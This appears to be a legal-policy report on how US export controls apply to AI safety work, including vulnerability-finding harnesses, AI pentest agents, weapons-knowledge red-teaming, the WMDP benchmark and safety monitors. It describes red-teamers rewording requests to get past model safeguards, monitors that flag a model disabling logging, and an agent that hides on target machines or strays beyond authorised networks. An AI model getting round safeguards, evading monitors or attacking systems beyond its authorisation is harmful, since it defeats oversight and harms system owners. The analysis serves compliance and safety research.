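BIS estimated that the rule would add 170 license applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each, they would take about 84 hours and cost $2,520 in total. The estimate includes only the time to complete the form. A small security company would probably spend far longer working out whether its product was listed and whether ACE covered the customer.

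### Who can't receive a tool under ACE

The August 2026 text in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* does not allow exports of intrusion tools to:

- anyone in an embargoed country such as Iran (Country Groups E:1 and E:2)
- government users from any country in Country Group D, whose five parts cover national security concerns, weapons proliferation and arms embargoes
- private users in Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China, with some exceptions

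ACE is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect information or systems without the permission of the system's owner, operator or administrator.

The exceptions for private users in China and similar countries are fairly broad. Banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies can receive intrusion tools. Other private users can receive them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A company in California can also share the tools with a Chinese engineer on its staff, because the limit on private users does not apply to deemed exports.

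The limits on governments are stricter. "Government" includes state research institutions, international governmental organizations, and utilities and airports in which a government controls at least 25% of the votes. It does not include banks or medical institutions, even state-owned ones. In 2021, Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan were in both Country Group D and a friendlier group, A:6. Their national computer emergency teams can receive intrusion tools for responding to attacks, and their police can receive digital evidence of attacks on banks and the other favored users. Exports to other government bodies there need a license or another exception.

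### Penetration tools with encryption, and code-breaking tools

Many penetration tools encrypt the traffic between the tester and the machines under attack. If a tool contains working encryption of a listed kind, the encryption entries take precedence over the intrusion entries. The tool is then normally a 5D002 item, and the exporter uses License Exception ENC instead of ACE.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* has a separate category for "network penetration tools" that can attack, disrupt or otherwise impair networks. These tools have the same terms as customized encryption, so governments other than those of close allies need a license. A product that only analyzes a network for weaknesses and adapts to it in real time has easier terms, and governments can also buy it under ENC.

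Entry 5A004 covers tools for defeating, weakening or bypassing information security. Paragraph 5A004.a covers cryptanalytic tools, which break encryption to recover keys or readable data. License Exception ENC allows sales of these tools only to private buyers, so selling them even to a close ally's government generally requires a license.

The table shows whether a buyer needs a license under these rules, assuming the exporter has completed any filing, the tool's use is authorized, and no catch-all control applies.

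| Buyer | Penetration tool without listed encryption (ACE) | Penetration tool with listed encryption (ENC) | Code-breaking tool under 5A004.a (ENC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company | No | No | No |
| French ministry | No | No | Yes |
| Brazilian ministry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese bank | No | No | No |
| Chinese retailer | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes |

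Encrypting a penetration tool's traffic thus makes it harder to sell to a Brazilian ministry and easier to sell to a Chinese retailer. Neither result has much to do with how dangerous the tool is. BIS reduced the difference between the two exceptions in May 2022 by adding ACE's ban on unauthorized use to ENC, as Soliman and colleagues explain, but they still treat buyers differently.

### A harness that tests whether a model can find flaws

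AI companies measure how well their models can find flaws in software, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They use a test harness, a program that gives the model software to examine on an isolated computer, records what the model does and scores the results.

A harness that only prompts a model to find flaws is probably not a listed intrusion tool. It controls a model and a test computer, not intrusion software, and it most resembles the debuggers that the British slides exclude. It would most likely be EAR99 unless it contained listed encryption, or validated the security functions of a listed product and so fell under 5B002.

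The answer is less certain if the harness has the model write working exploits and then launches them at protected machines to see which succeed. Entry 4D004 describes generating and delivering intrusion software. The developer could argue that the harness is specially designed for scoring models, but the entry has no exclusion for research or safety testing. A company planning to send such a harness abroad should ask BIS for a classification.

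The test results need a separate check. A score, such as 31 flaws found out of 50, would not help anyone develop intrusion software. A full record of how the model defeated each protection might help, so it could be 4E001.c technology. The company can send the record to whoever maintains the flawed software, because that is vulnerability disclosure. Sending it to another AI company to compare the two models is not vulnerability disclosure, because the second company isn't responsible for fixing the flaws.

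ACE would still cover most such exchanges between private companies outside Country Groups D:1 and D:5. It would also let a British government institute receive the record. Sending the record to a government-run AI institute in Taiwan would require a license or another exception, even for the same safety research.

### An agent that attacks a network with permission

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that tests clients' networks by looking for a way in, launching exploits and controlling the machines it enters. The general-purpose model inside the agent is probably not specially designed for intrusion, but the software that lets the model carry out attacks very probably is. That software would fall under 4D004, or under 5D002 if it contained listed encryption.

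The agent stays on the list even if the client consents. Consent matters only in deciding whether an exception applies, because both exceptions exclude unauthorized use, and it has to cover every system the agent affects. A human tester can usually tell where the client's network ends and a supplier's begins, but an agent that chooses its own targets might cross that line. If the company had seen this happen in its own trials, BIS could argue that the company had "reason to know" of unauthorized use when it exported the agent. Strict technical limits on where the agent can go would therefore help with export compliance as well as safety.

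What the company exports also depends on where the agent runs. If the agent runs on a server in Virginia and sends only exploits to a client in Brazil, the company is exporting the exploits, which are not listed items. If the company installs the agent on the client's own computers, it is exporting the agent. A tester who takes the agent abroad on a laptop may be able to use the exceptions for tools of the trade.

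If software on a target machine meets the definition of intrusion software and also commands or delivers other intrusion software, BIS's guidance treats it as intrusion software, which is not itself controlled. An agent that installed itself on a target machine, hid from its defenses and launched further attacks from there might therefore be EAR99, while a more cautious agent that stayed on the tester's computer would be under 4D004. BIS wrote the guidance before such agents were common, so a company should be wary of relying on it.

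### A weakness in a cipher

An AI model can also find a weakness in a cipher rather than in a program that uses it. The finding is information, so the entries for tools do not cover it, and a mathematical shortcut is not normally know-how for intrusion software. The finding is more likely to fall under 5E002, which includes know-how for developing the code-breaking tools in 5A004. A detailed method that made a practical code-breaking tool possible could well be "required" for that tool, but a bare statement that a cipher is weaker than experts thought should not qualify.

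In that case, ENC would let the finder share the method with private companies in closely allied countries after filing a classification request. The finder would generally need a license to share it with governments or with anyone outside those countries. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would not help, because it applies to 4E001 and not to 5E002. An AI company could therefore tell a Brazilian bank how to exploit a bug in the bank's software, but might need a license to explain how to break the cipher that protects the bank's payments.

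Publishing the method would take it outside the export regulations, as it does for other know-how. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which Anthropic published earlier in 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Published penetration tools are also outside the regulations, though encryption software must meet extra conditions.

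### The findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of a more serious set of findings. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, the companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

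The labs had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, goes further. It reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), and that the agency was considering three rules:

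- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with commercial AI
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result

Barrett (2026) reported on December 8, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputed the impression that it was holding back AI. Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, wrote in the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the agency described its work with the labs as protection against foreign spies.

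Neither the joint statement nor these reports mention the use of export law. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. It noted that the Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography, but it reported no order from the department. On the public evidence as of December 8, the labs paused at the government's request, not because of a license requirement.

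Export law would also be a poor basis for a general pause, because it restricts transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals but does not stop American staff from doing research in an American office. If the unpublished methods count as 5E002 technology, however, the labs might need a license to explain them to an allied government that wanted to check its own systems. The labs would not need a license to repeat the public advice to switch to post-quantum encryption.

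In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards on tasks such as finding software flaws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone. The department lifted most of the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

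There is a good case for keeping the December methods secret for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, and many other organizations will need at least as long. Pausing the research is harder to justify. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, expects foreign AI companies to continue regardless. Clearances could also exclude the labs' foreign cryptographers, some of whom might lose access to their own work.

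Grubbs adds that engineers need capable models to work out which systems are vulnerable and to design replacements. Anthropic has since banned customers, including those it has verified for security work, from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It acknowledges that its new safeguards may block some legitimate mathematics, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Those sessions could still make up a large share of cryptographers' use. An American professor who needs no export license to study a cipher may now be unable to use Claude for the work.

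## Testing AI models for weapons knowledge

AI companies also test whether their models could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. These tests rarely need listed equipment or software, but they can still fall under export controls because a thorough test may produce weapons-related know-how that a company can't freely show to its own foreign staff.

### How a weapons-knowledge test works

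Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe how laboratories look for the dangerous part of this knowledge. Bloomfield teaches law at Fordham University, and Khawam and Schnabel are former State Department lawyers who now work at the Law Reform Institute. A typical test goes roughly as follows:

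1. Biosecurity specialists divide the path to a weapon into stages and write questions or tasks for each.
2. Testers give these to the model. Some are short questions, and others are long conversations or projects with many steps. For some skills, testers substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one.
3. Red-teamers, who play the part of attackers, try to get past the model's safeguards, for example by rewording a request.
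4. Specialists grade the answers and judge whether the model would make an attacker more capable.
5. The team reports its findings, and the company improves its safeguards.

Testing a model for weapons knowledge produces prompts, answer keys, transcripts, scores, notes on how the red-teamers succeeded and a final report. Few people are qualified to do this work. Companies hire outside evaluators such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights and also work with the British government's AI institute. Many of the best specialists are citizens of Canada, Britain or European Union countries.

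### When a test record is controlled

Two sets of US rules can apply to these records. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat unpublished information on how to produce listed pathogens and toxins as controlled technology. Bloomfield and colleagues give Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data", which includes information required to develop or produce biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

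The deemed export rule applies under both regimes. If a red-teamer in Washington sends controlled test results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the transfer counts as an export to the United Kingdom.

Much of a test record would not meet these definitions. A score measures a model's knowledge without disclosing it. A question usually contains no method, though a detailed one might. Notes on how red-teamers got past a safeguard describe the model rather than a pathogen. Answer keys and transcripts are more likely to be controlled, but the license requirements for pathogens and toxins in BIS's *Part 742* apply to know-how for producing or disposing of a listed agent. An answer about a disease's history or symptoms would normally fall outside them.

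Published information is also exempt, and models learn largely from public text. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Law Reform Institute essay in Just Security, argues that this doesn't exempt everything a model writes, for three reasons. A model can combine scattered facts into a method that none of its sources contains. Some of its training data may not count as public under the ITAR, which include only information available through certain channels, such as bookstores and libraries. A reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model. The first reason matters most for safety tests, because testers are looking for the ability to combine facts in this way.

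Wrong answers are harder to classify. A method that would fail may not be "required" for producing anything, but someone first has to recognize that it would fail. The person best able to judge that may be a foreign specialist who isn't yet allowed to see the transcript.

### Which colleagues need a license

Under the EAR, the license requirement depends largely on whether the colleague's country belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. Until December 2023, sharing know-how for producing listed pathogens generally required a license, even for close allies. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) now allows most of that know-how to be shared with citizens of member countries without a license.

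The easier treatment does not extend to ricin and saxitoxin. Know-how for producing these toxins still needs a license for every destination, and Part 742 explicitly includes Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Federal Register (2024) identifies the two toxins as items 1C351.d.15 and .16.

This affects an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, in which a Canadian researcher at an AI company writes prompts to test whether a model will explain how to make ricin. They suggest that the Australia Group treatment may be enough for a laboratory whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. But it would not cover this researcher if the model's answer contained controlled information.

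The table applies the rules to colleagues who work in the United States, assuming that no license exception or catch-all control applies.

| What the record contains | Canadian, British or German colleague | South African colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | No license | No license |
| A method from a published article | No license | No license |
| Unpublished know-how for producing most listed viruses and bacteria | No license | Commerce license |
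| Unpublished know-how for producing ricin or saxitoxin | Commerce license | Commerce license |
| Technical data on an agent designed or modified for military use | State Department authorization | State Department authorization |

The last row covers another of their examples, in which an American evaluator shares a test protocol that reveals how to turn anthrax into a weapon with a British employee of an AI company. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. Because past citizenships also count under the ITAR, a British tester who was once South African would need authorization for both countries.

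In a third example, an academic from the European Union analyzes test reports at an American university. The reports could fall under either regime, or partly under each. A long conversation with a model might begin with growing a listed bacterium, which a German academic, for example, can read about without a license, and then turn to military modifications. The laboratory would need to notice the change of subject before the academic read further.

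Laboratories usually test for chemical and nuclear knowledge at the same time. Know-how for producing listed chemical precursors gets the same Australia Group treatment as most pathogens. Nuclear items have their own groups of exempt countries, and the Energy Department separately licenses some assistance to foreign nuclear programs, so one round of tests could involve three departments.

### Licensing times and test schedules

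Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first license from either agency can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their tests within weeks. For example, a company might have a model ready for testing on March 1 and plan to release it on March 22. If the company applies for a license on March 1 and receives it 30 days later, the foreign specialist can't start until March 31, nine days after the planned release.

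The company could delay the release, use only American testers or break the law. Using only Americans could be a serious obstacle because the pool of experts is small. A paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, and helped to fix them, had contributors from institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain.

The delay need not happen with every model. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A laboratory that employs the same South African virologist all year could apply once, well before the next test. This would help less if the laboratory hired an outside expert at short notice, or if a test revealed knowledge in a field the application did not mention. Test results are hard to describe in advance because the purpose of a test is to learn what the model knows.

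BIS seems more likely to delay a license than to refuse it. It reviews applications for chemical and biological items case by case and denies those that would make a "material contribution" to a weapon. It also considers the reliability of the people involved and the controls in their country. A screened British scientist working on a contained safety test should do well on all of these criteria.

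Government testers can also use License Exception GOV under the EAR, which covers some transfers to foreign agencies that work with the United States or its allies on counterproliferation or biodefense. It might let a laboratory share results with the British institute for official use, but not with a private British contractor.

Companies can also limit what each employee sees. Universities and defense firms use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access restrictions, training, logs and audits. Just Security's essay recommends them for AI companies, partly because foreign employees may use internal models that still lack the safeguards of public versions. Under such a plan, a Canadian biologist could write questions and see scores while an American colleague read the riskiest transcripts. But the biologist could not then check those transcripts for subtle errors, which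 may be what the company hired them to do.

### Is testing a form of support for weapons?

US persons need a license to support chemical or biological weapons work, even when every tester is American. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, support includes any service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" such work. No license exceptions apply, and BIS must deny an application if the support would make a material contribution to a weapon.

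The EAR's definition of a US person includes anyone in the United States. The Canadian researcher in California therefore counts as a US person under this rule, despite counting as a foreign person when reading a controlled transcript.

A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon has, on a literal reading of the rules, caused a machine to produce part of a weapon's design. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this should not count as support, because testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and a good-faith effort to prevent misuse does not assist or benefit weapons work. But BIS has not confirmed this reading, so they worry that researchers will avoid useful tests for fear of prison.

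Their reading is probably right. The rule prohibits support for the design or production of weapons "in or by" some country or destination, which suggests that there must be a real project to support. A contained test involves no such project, and the tester knows of none. The argument would be weaker if a company tested models for a foreign defense ministry that it knew had a weapons program, or sent the transcripts to people it had reason to distrust. The word "may" also makes the rule broad enough that a cautious company lawyer could ask for written confirmation before approving the test.

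### A benchmark without the most sensitive questions

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by writing tests that are safe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Writing them cost more than $200,000.

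The questions concern knowledge that comes before, lies close to or forms part of something more dangerous. To keep out sensitive material, the team used several filters:

- Specialists flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team removed them at once.
- Two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question.
- With guidance from outside lawyers, the team reviewed the publication for compliance with the EAR and ITAR.

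*The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, one of the organizations behind the project, also mentions the legal advice. The team did not want to help attackers, so it would almost certainly have removed the most dangerous questions even without any export law. This makes it hard to tell how much of the filtering was due to the legal rules alone.

The filtering makes the test less direct. A low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. If the removed questions were harder or of a different kind, the public score could also be misleading about the most dangerous knowledge.

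Li and colleagues checked this with 122 sensitive biology questions that they had removed from the public set, about one for every ten that stayed, and kept as a private test. They gave both sets to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after using a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from it. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the private questions was similar both times.

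This is encouraging, but the team ran this check on only one small model. With 122 questions, a score near 64% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The private set covered only biology, although the team had also screened the chemistry questions with extra care.

Other weaknesses come from the multiple-choice format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, kept only 868 of the biology questions for its stricter test, because three other models could guess the answers to the rest from the choices alone. Scores have also risen, which leaves less room to tell strong models apart. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), four open models scored between 78% and 86% on biology and between 65% and 77% on chemistry.

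Researchers continue to use WMDP because they can run it cheaply and share every result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes the chemistry questions but cautions that they measure relevant knowledge, not the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that a lower score does not prove that developers have fully removed a dangerous ability.

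A harder test would need questions closer to real weapons work. Its makers could not responsibly publish those questions, so they would have to keep the test private, and the nationality rules could then limit who may write, read and grade it.

### What OpenAI and the three lawyers asked for

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which regulations it should change to promote AI (Federal Register, 2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied for the company on October 27. He asked BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which runs the ITAR, to either provide "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work or confirm that companies don't need them. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work and "other sensitive domains".

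In its letter, OpenAI said it wanted companies to be able to test with vetted staff without a "lengthy license approval process". The letter is good evidence that a leading company sees the rules as an obstacle. It also suggests that OpenAI was unsure whether the law required licenses for this work. But OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, and it did not say in the letter how long any approval took.

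Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the agencies first issue guidance that explains which licenses to use, sets guaranteed response times and confirms that good-faith testing does not break the rule on supporting weapons. The agencies would then create a safe harbor, with a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. This would let approved organizations test with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time.

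The safe harbor's conditions might limit it to people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, security procedures, audits and records for the government to inspect. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's reference to vetted staff. They seem justified, because a set of successful test transcripts could be more useful to an attacker than the model itself, which would normally refuse many of the requests. But if the record-keeping condition required a company to keep every transcript, the company would also have to protect them all from theft.

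Limiting the safe harbor to low-risk countries would reduce its effect. Citizens of Australia Group countries can already receive most pathogen know-how under the EAR without a license, so the safe harbor would mainly help them under the ITAR and with the two toxins. A South African or Brazilian specialist might still need a license for nearly everything controlled. Guidance on the weapons-support rule would help every tester, and BIS could issue it without creating an exception.

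### Liability for what models tell the public

The same rules also give companies a reason to test their models. If a public model tells a foreign user how to produce a listed pathogen, the answer may be an illegal export. The Just Security essay argues that the exporter would most likely be the company that built and deployed the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model.

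The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who used to classify products for the State Department's export control office to test whether AI models can produce controlled information. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons, without using tricks to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it describes the result as a proof of concept. The test shows that the legal question is real, but it does not measure how often ordinary users receive such answers.

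A company can't classify every answer as its model generates it, because classification can take an expert hours and depends on the user's nationality, which the user can lie about. Testing lets the company find the subjects where a controlled answer is most likely and strengthen its safeguards there. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the agencies to make testing easier and put more pressure on companies to do it.

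How well export controls encourage testing depends on enforcement. A company that thinks the agencies will never pursue it for a chatbot's answer has little extra reason to test. Testing might increase its legal risk, because a report documenting controlled answers could help prosecutors show that the company knew about them when it released the model. A safe harbor could reduce that risk by protecting companies that tested carefully and acted on the results.

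### The official response in 2026

As of December 8, 2026, neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have published an answer to OpenAI's request. The closest White House action was a June 2 executive order on advanced AI. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a plan to check models for national security risks 30 days before public release. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary (2026) emphasizes cybersecurity standards and the defense of government networks.

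The Commerce Department's June 12 order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models was about hacking, but it also affected people who might test for weapons knowledge. It required a license even for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 26, the department exempted those employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5. Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the department lifted the restrictions more generally on June 30.

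So for two weeks, a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic needed a license to use a model they might have helped build. It is unclear whether this interrupted any tests of weapons knowledge.

The order also treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel because it departs from BIS's long-standing position on software used over the internet. That position never exempted answers containing controlled know-how, so the claim that such an answer is an export has a firmer legal basis than the claim that all access to a model is one.

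There is still no public evidence that export rules have delayed a weapons-knowledge test. Neither Bloomfield and colleagues nor OpenAI's letter names a test that had to wait for a license, or a company that obtained one for testing, and no example has come to light elsewhere. Delays could have gone unreported, because the government does not normally publish license applications. It also keeps private the letters in which it tells a company that it needs a license, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A company that excluded its foreign experts from a test would create no licensing record. AI companies could help by publishing how many licenses they have sought for testing, how long each took and how often they excluded a specialist because of nationality.

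## Model weights, monitors and open-source safety software

Most software that AI companies use to supervise and test their models doesn't encrypt data or attack anything, and no entry on the US control lists describes it. It usually needs a license only if its developers built it for a listed item, such as a weapon, or if the buyer or intended use is forbidden. Model weights had their own entry from January 2025 to November 2026, but the government never enforced it.

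### Filters, monitors and interpretability tools

A safety classifier is usually a small model that scores requests and answers so that a company can block the harmful ones. A monitor follows a model through a longer task and raises an alarm if, for example, the model tries to turn off logging. Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the numbers a model computes and find out how it reached an answer. An evaluation framework gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results.

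If the developer keeps such a tool private, it is most likely EAR99, so an ordinary customer in most countries can receive it without a license. Running the tool on a controlled chip doesn't change this, because the chip entries cover software specially designed for developing or producing the chip, and a monitor isn't designed for either purpose.

A tool and its training data can have different export classifications. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons learns from examples of dangerous questions and answers. The classifier only produces a score, so it is unlikely to be "required" for making a pathogen, but some of the examples might contain controlled know-how. A company could then sell the classifier to a customer in South Africa without a license but need one to send the training data, even if the customer only wanted to check it for gaps.

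### A general monitor and a monitor for a weapon

According to SIPRI's analysis, data and models come closer to being controlled as developers tailor them to a particular use. Suppose an American company sells a monitor that watches AI agents for actions their users did not approve. Its learning algorithm is public, its training data comes from many agents, and its customers include banks and hospitals. Nothing about it is specific to a listed item. The monitor would probably stay off the weapons list even if a drone manufacturer bought it, especially if the seller has early design documents showing that it meant the monitor for general use.

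The manufacturer then orders a special version to stop a drone's targeting model from firing when it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The algorithm is the same and still has too many other uses to be "required". But engineers select recordings from the drone's cameras and label each mistake. This data could well be controlled, and the monitor they train on it very probably is, because it is part of how the weapon works. The Wassenaar munitions list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22), and the monitor's purpose of protecting civilians doesn't affect the test under either one.

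According to SIPRI, many arms producers label their own data or commission a private data set, which makes classification easier. Off-the-shelf models are harder to classify because a weapon may use one not designed for weapons. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

Under the international standards that SIPRI describes, catch-all controls cover unlisted software for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. SIPRI suggests extending them to other high-risk buyers who might use AI in serious human rights abuses. This extension could affect safety tools more than a new list entry would, because a government could take a classifier that detects dangerous requests and retrain it to detect political dissent.

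### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS chose to control weights. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while the weights take expensive training to produce. BIS feared that advanced models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, and that exporting their weights even to an ally increased the risk of theft.

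The entry covered unpublished model weights if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips would need about 117 days to do that many, even at its theoretical top speed on 16-bit numbers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, so the entry initially covered no existing model.

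The entry excluded:

- open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download
- closed models based on an open-weight model, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher
- closed models that took less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model

Suppose a company took an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and used another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to turn it into a monitor. The added training would be less than a quarter of the total, which is 5.75 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the monitor's weights would have been exempt even if the company kept them secret. The third exclusion would have raised the threshold over time as open-weight models improved.

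Exporters needed a license to send covered weights to any destination. BIS would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 favored places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Recipients from those places could use License Exception AIA instead if they stored the weights outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and met storage conditions on data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff reliability. The entry also applied to models that foreign companies had trained on controlled US chips.

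No company ever had to comply with the control on model weights, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed that it was still legally in effect in May 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS planned to repeal the Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026, but BIS did not repeal it until November 19. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removed 4E091 from the list.

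### Controls on models since then

Unpublished model weights are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but no entry on the control list names them. They would be controlled technology only if they were "required" for a listed item. That is unlikely for a general-purpose model, so its weights are most likely EAR99. The weights of a model trained only to design a listed type of laser might be controlled.

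BIS's November 2026 rule limits the computing power that data centers can provide to Chinese companies but did not replace the control on weights. The only new control on models in 2026 was a short-lived one in the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic.

The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a license where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The firm also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence power to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

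A letter like this applies only to the company that receives it. Mayer Brown says BIS could create a general control by adding models above a technical threshold to ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items without a permanent entry. BIS had not announced such a control as of December 8.

### When auditors and monitors need the weights

An outside auditor can test a model's answers without its weights, but may want a copy of the weights to study the model's inner workings or check whether an attacker could remove its safeguards. The table shows how 4E091 would have treated four cases involving a covered American model, and how the rules have treated them since its repeal. The table assumes that the weights are EAR99 and that no catch-all control or special letter applies.

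| Transfer | Under 4E091, if enforced | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to an auditor in London | No license if the auditor met the storage conditions | No license |
| Weights to an auditor in São Paulo | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| Monitor fine-tuned from the weights to a bank in São Paulo | Very probably the same as the weights themselves | No license |
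| Answers from a server in Virginia to either auditor | No transfer of weights | No license |

In the third case, the monitor is fine-tuned from a model already trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would have crossed the threshold before the safety team began work. A small monitor trained from scratch on the large model's answers, or one based on an open-weight model, might have stayed below it. The entry therefore gave companies a reason to build monitors for export from weaker models, although a weaker monitor may miss things that a stronger one would catch.

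Interpretability researchers sometimes train a second, smaller model to translate the numbers inside a large model into recognizable concepts. The smaller model has its own weights and far less training, so exporting it would probably not have counted as exporting the large model. But it is of limited use to an auditor who can't run the large model.

The entry exempted foreign staff in the United States who were "permanent regular employees" of companies based there or in the favored places. Outside reviewers are often visiting academics or contractors, who might not have qualified.

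The repeal made audits abroad easier, but it also removed the only export rule that set security standards for storing the weights. Those standards helped safety somewhat, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitors. A company that sends weights to an auditor now has to set the standards itself by contract. It may prefer to keep the weights in-house and let the auditor use them remotely.

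### Sending weights and answering prompts

Sending model weights abroad gives the recipient a working copy of the model. A person who uses a hosted model sends prompts to the company's server and receives answers, but the weights stay on the server. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* describes what crosses the border in this case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

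The June letter treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS's advisory opinions on hosted software from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter stretched the rules, because a user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had also written in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

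The best argument for the government's view is that enough access to a model can partly replace possession of it. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The essay's counterargument is that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, since sending them object code is an ordinary export.

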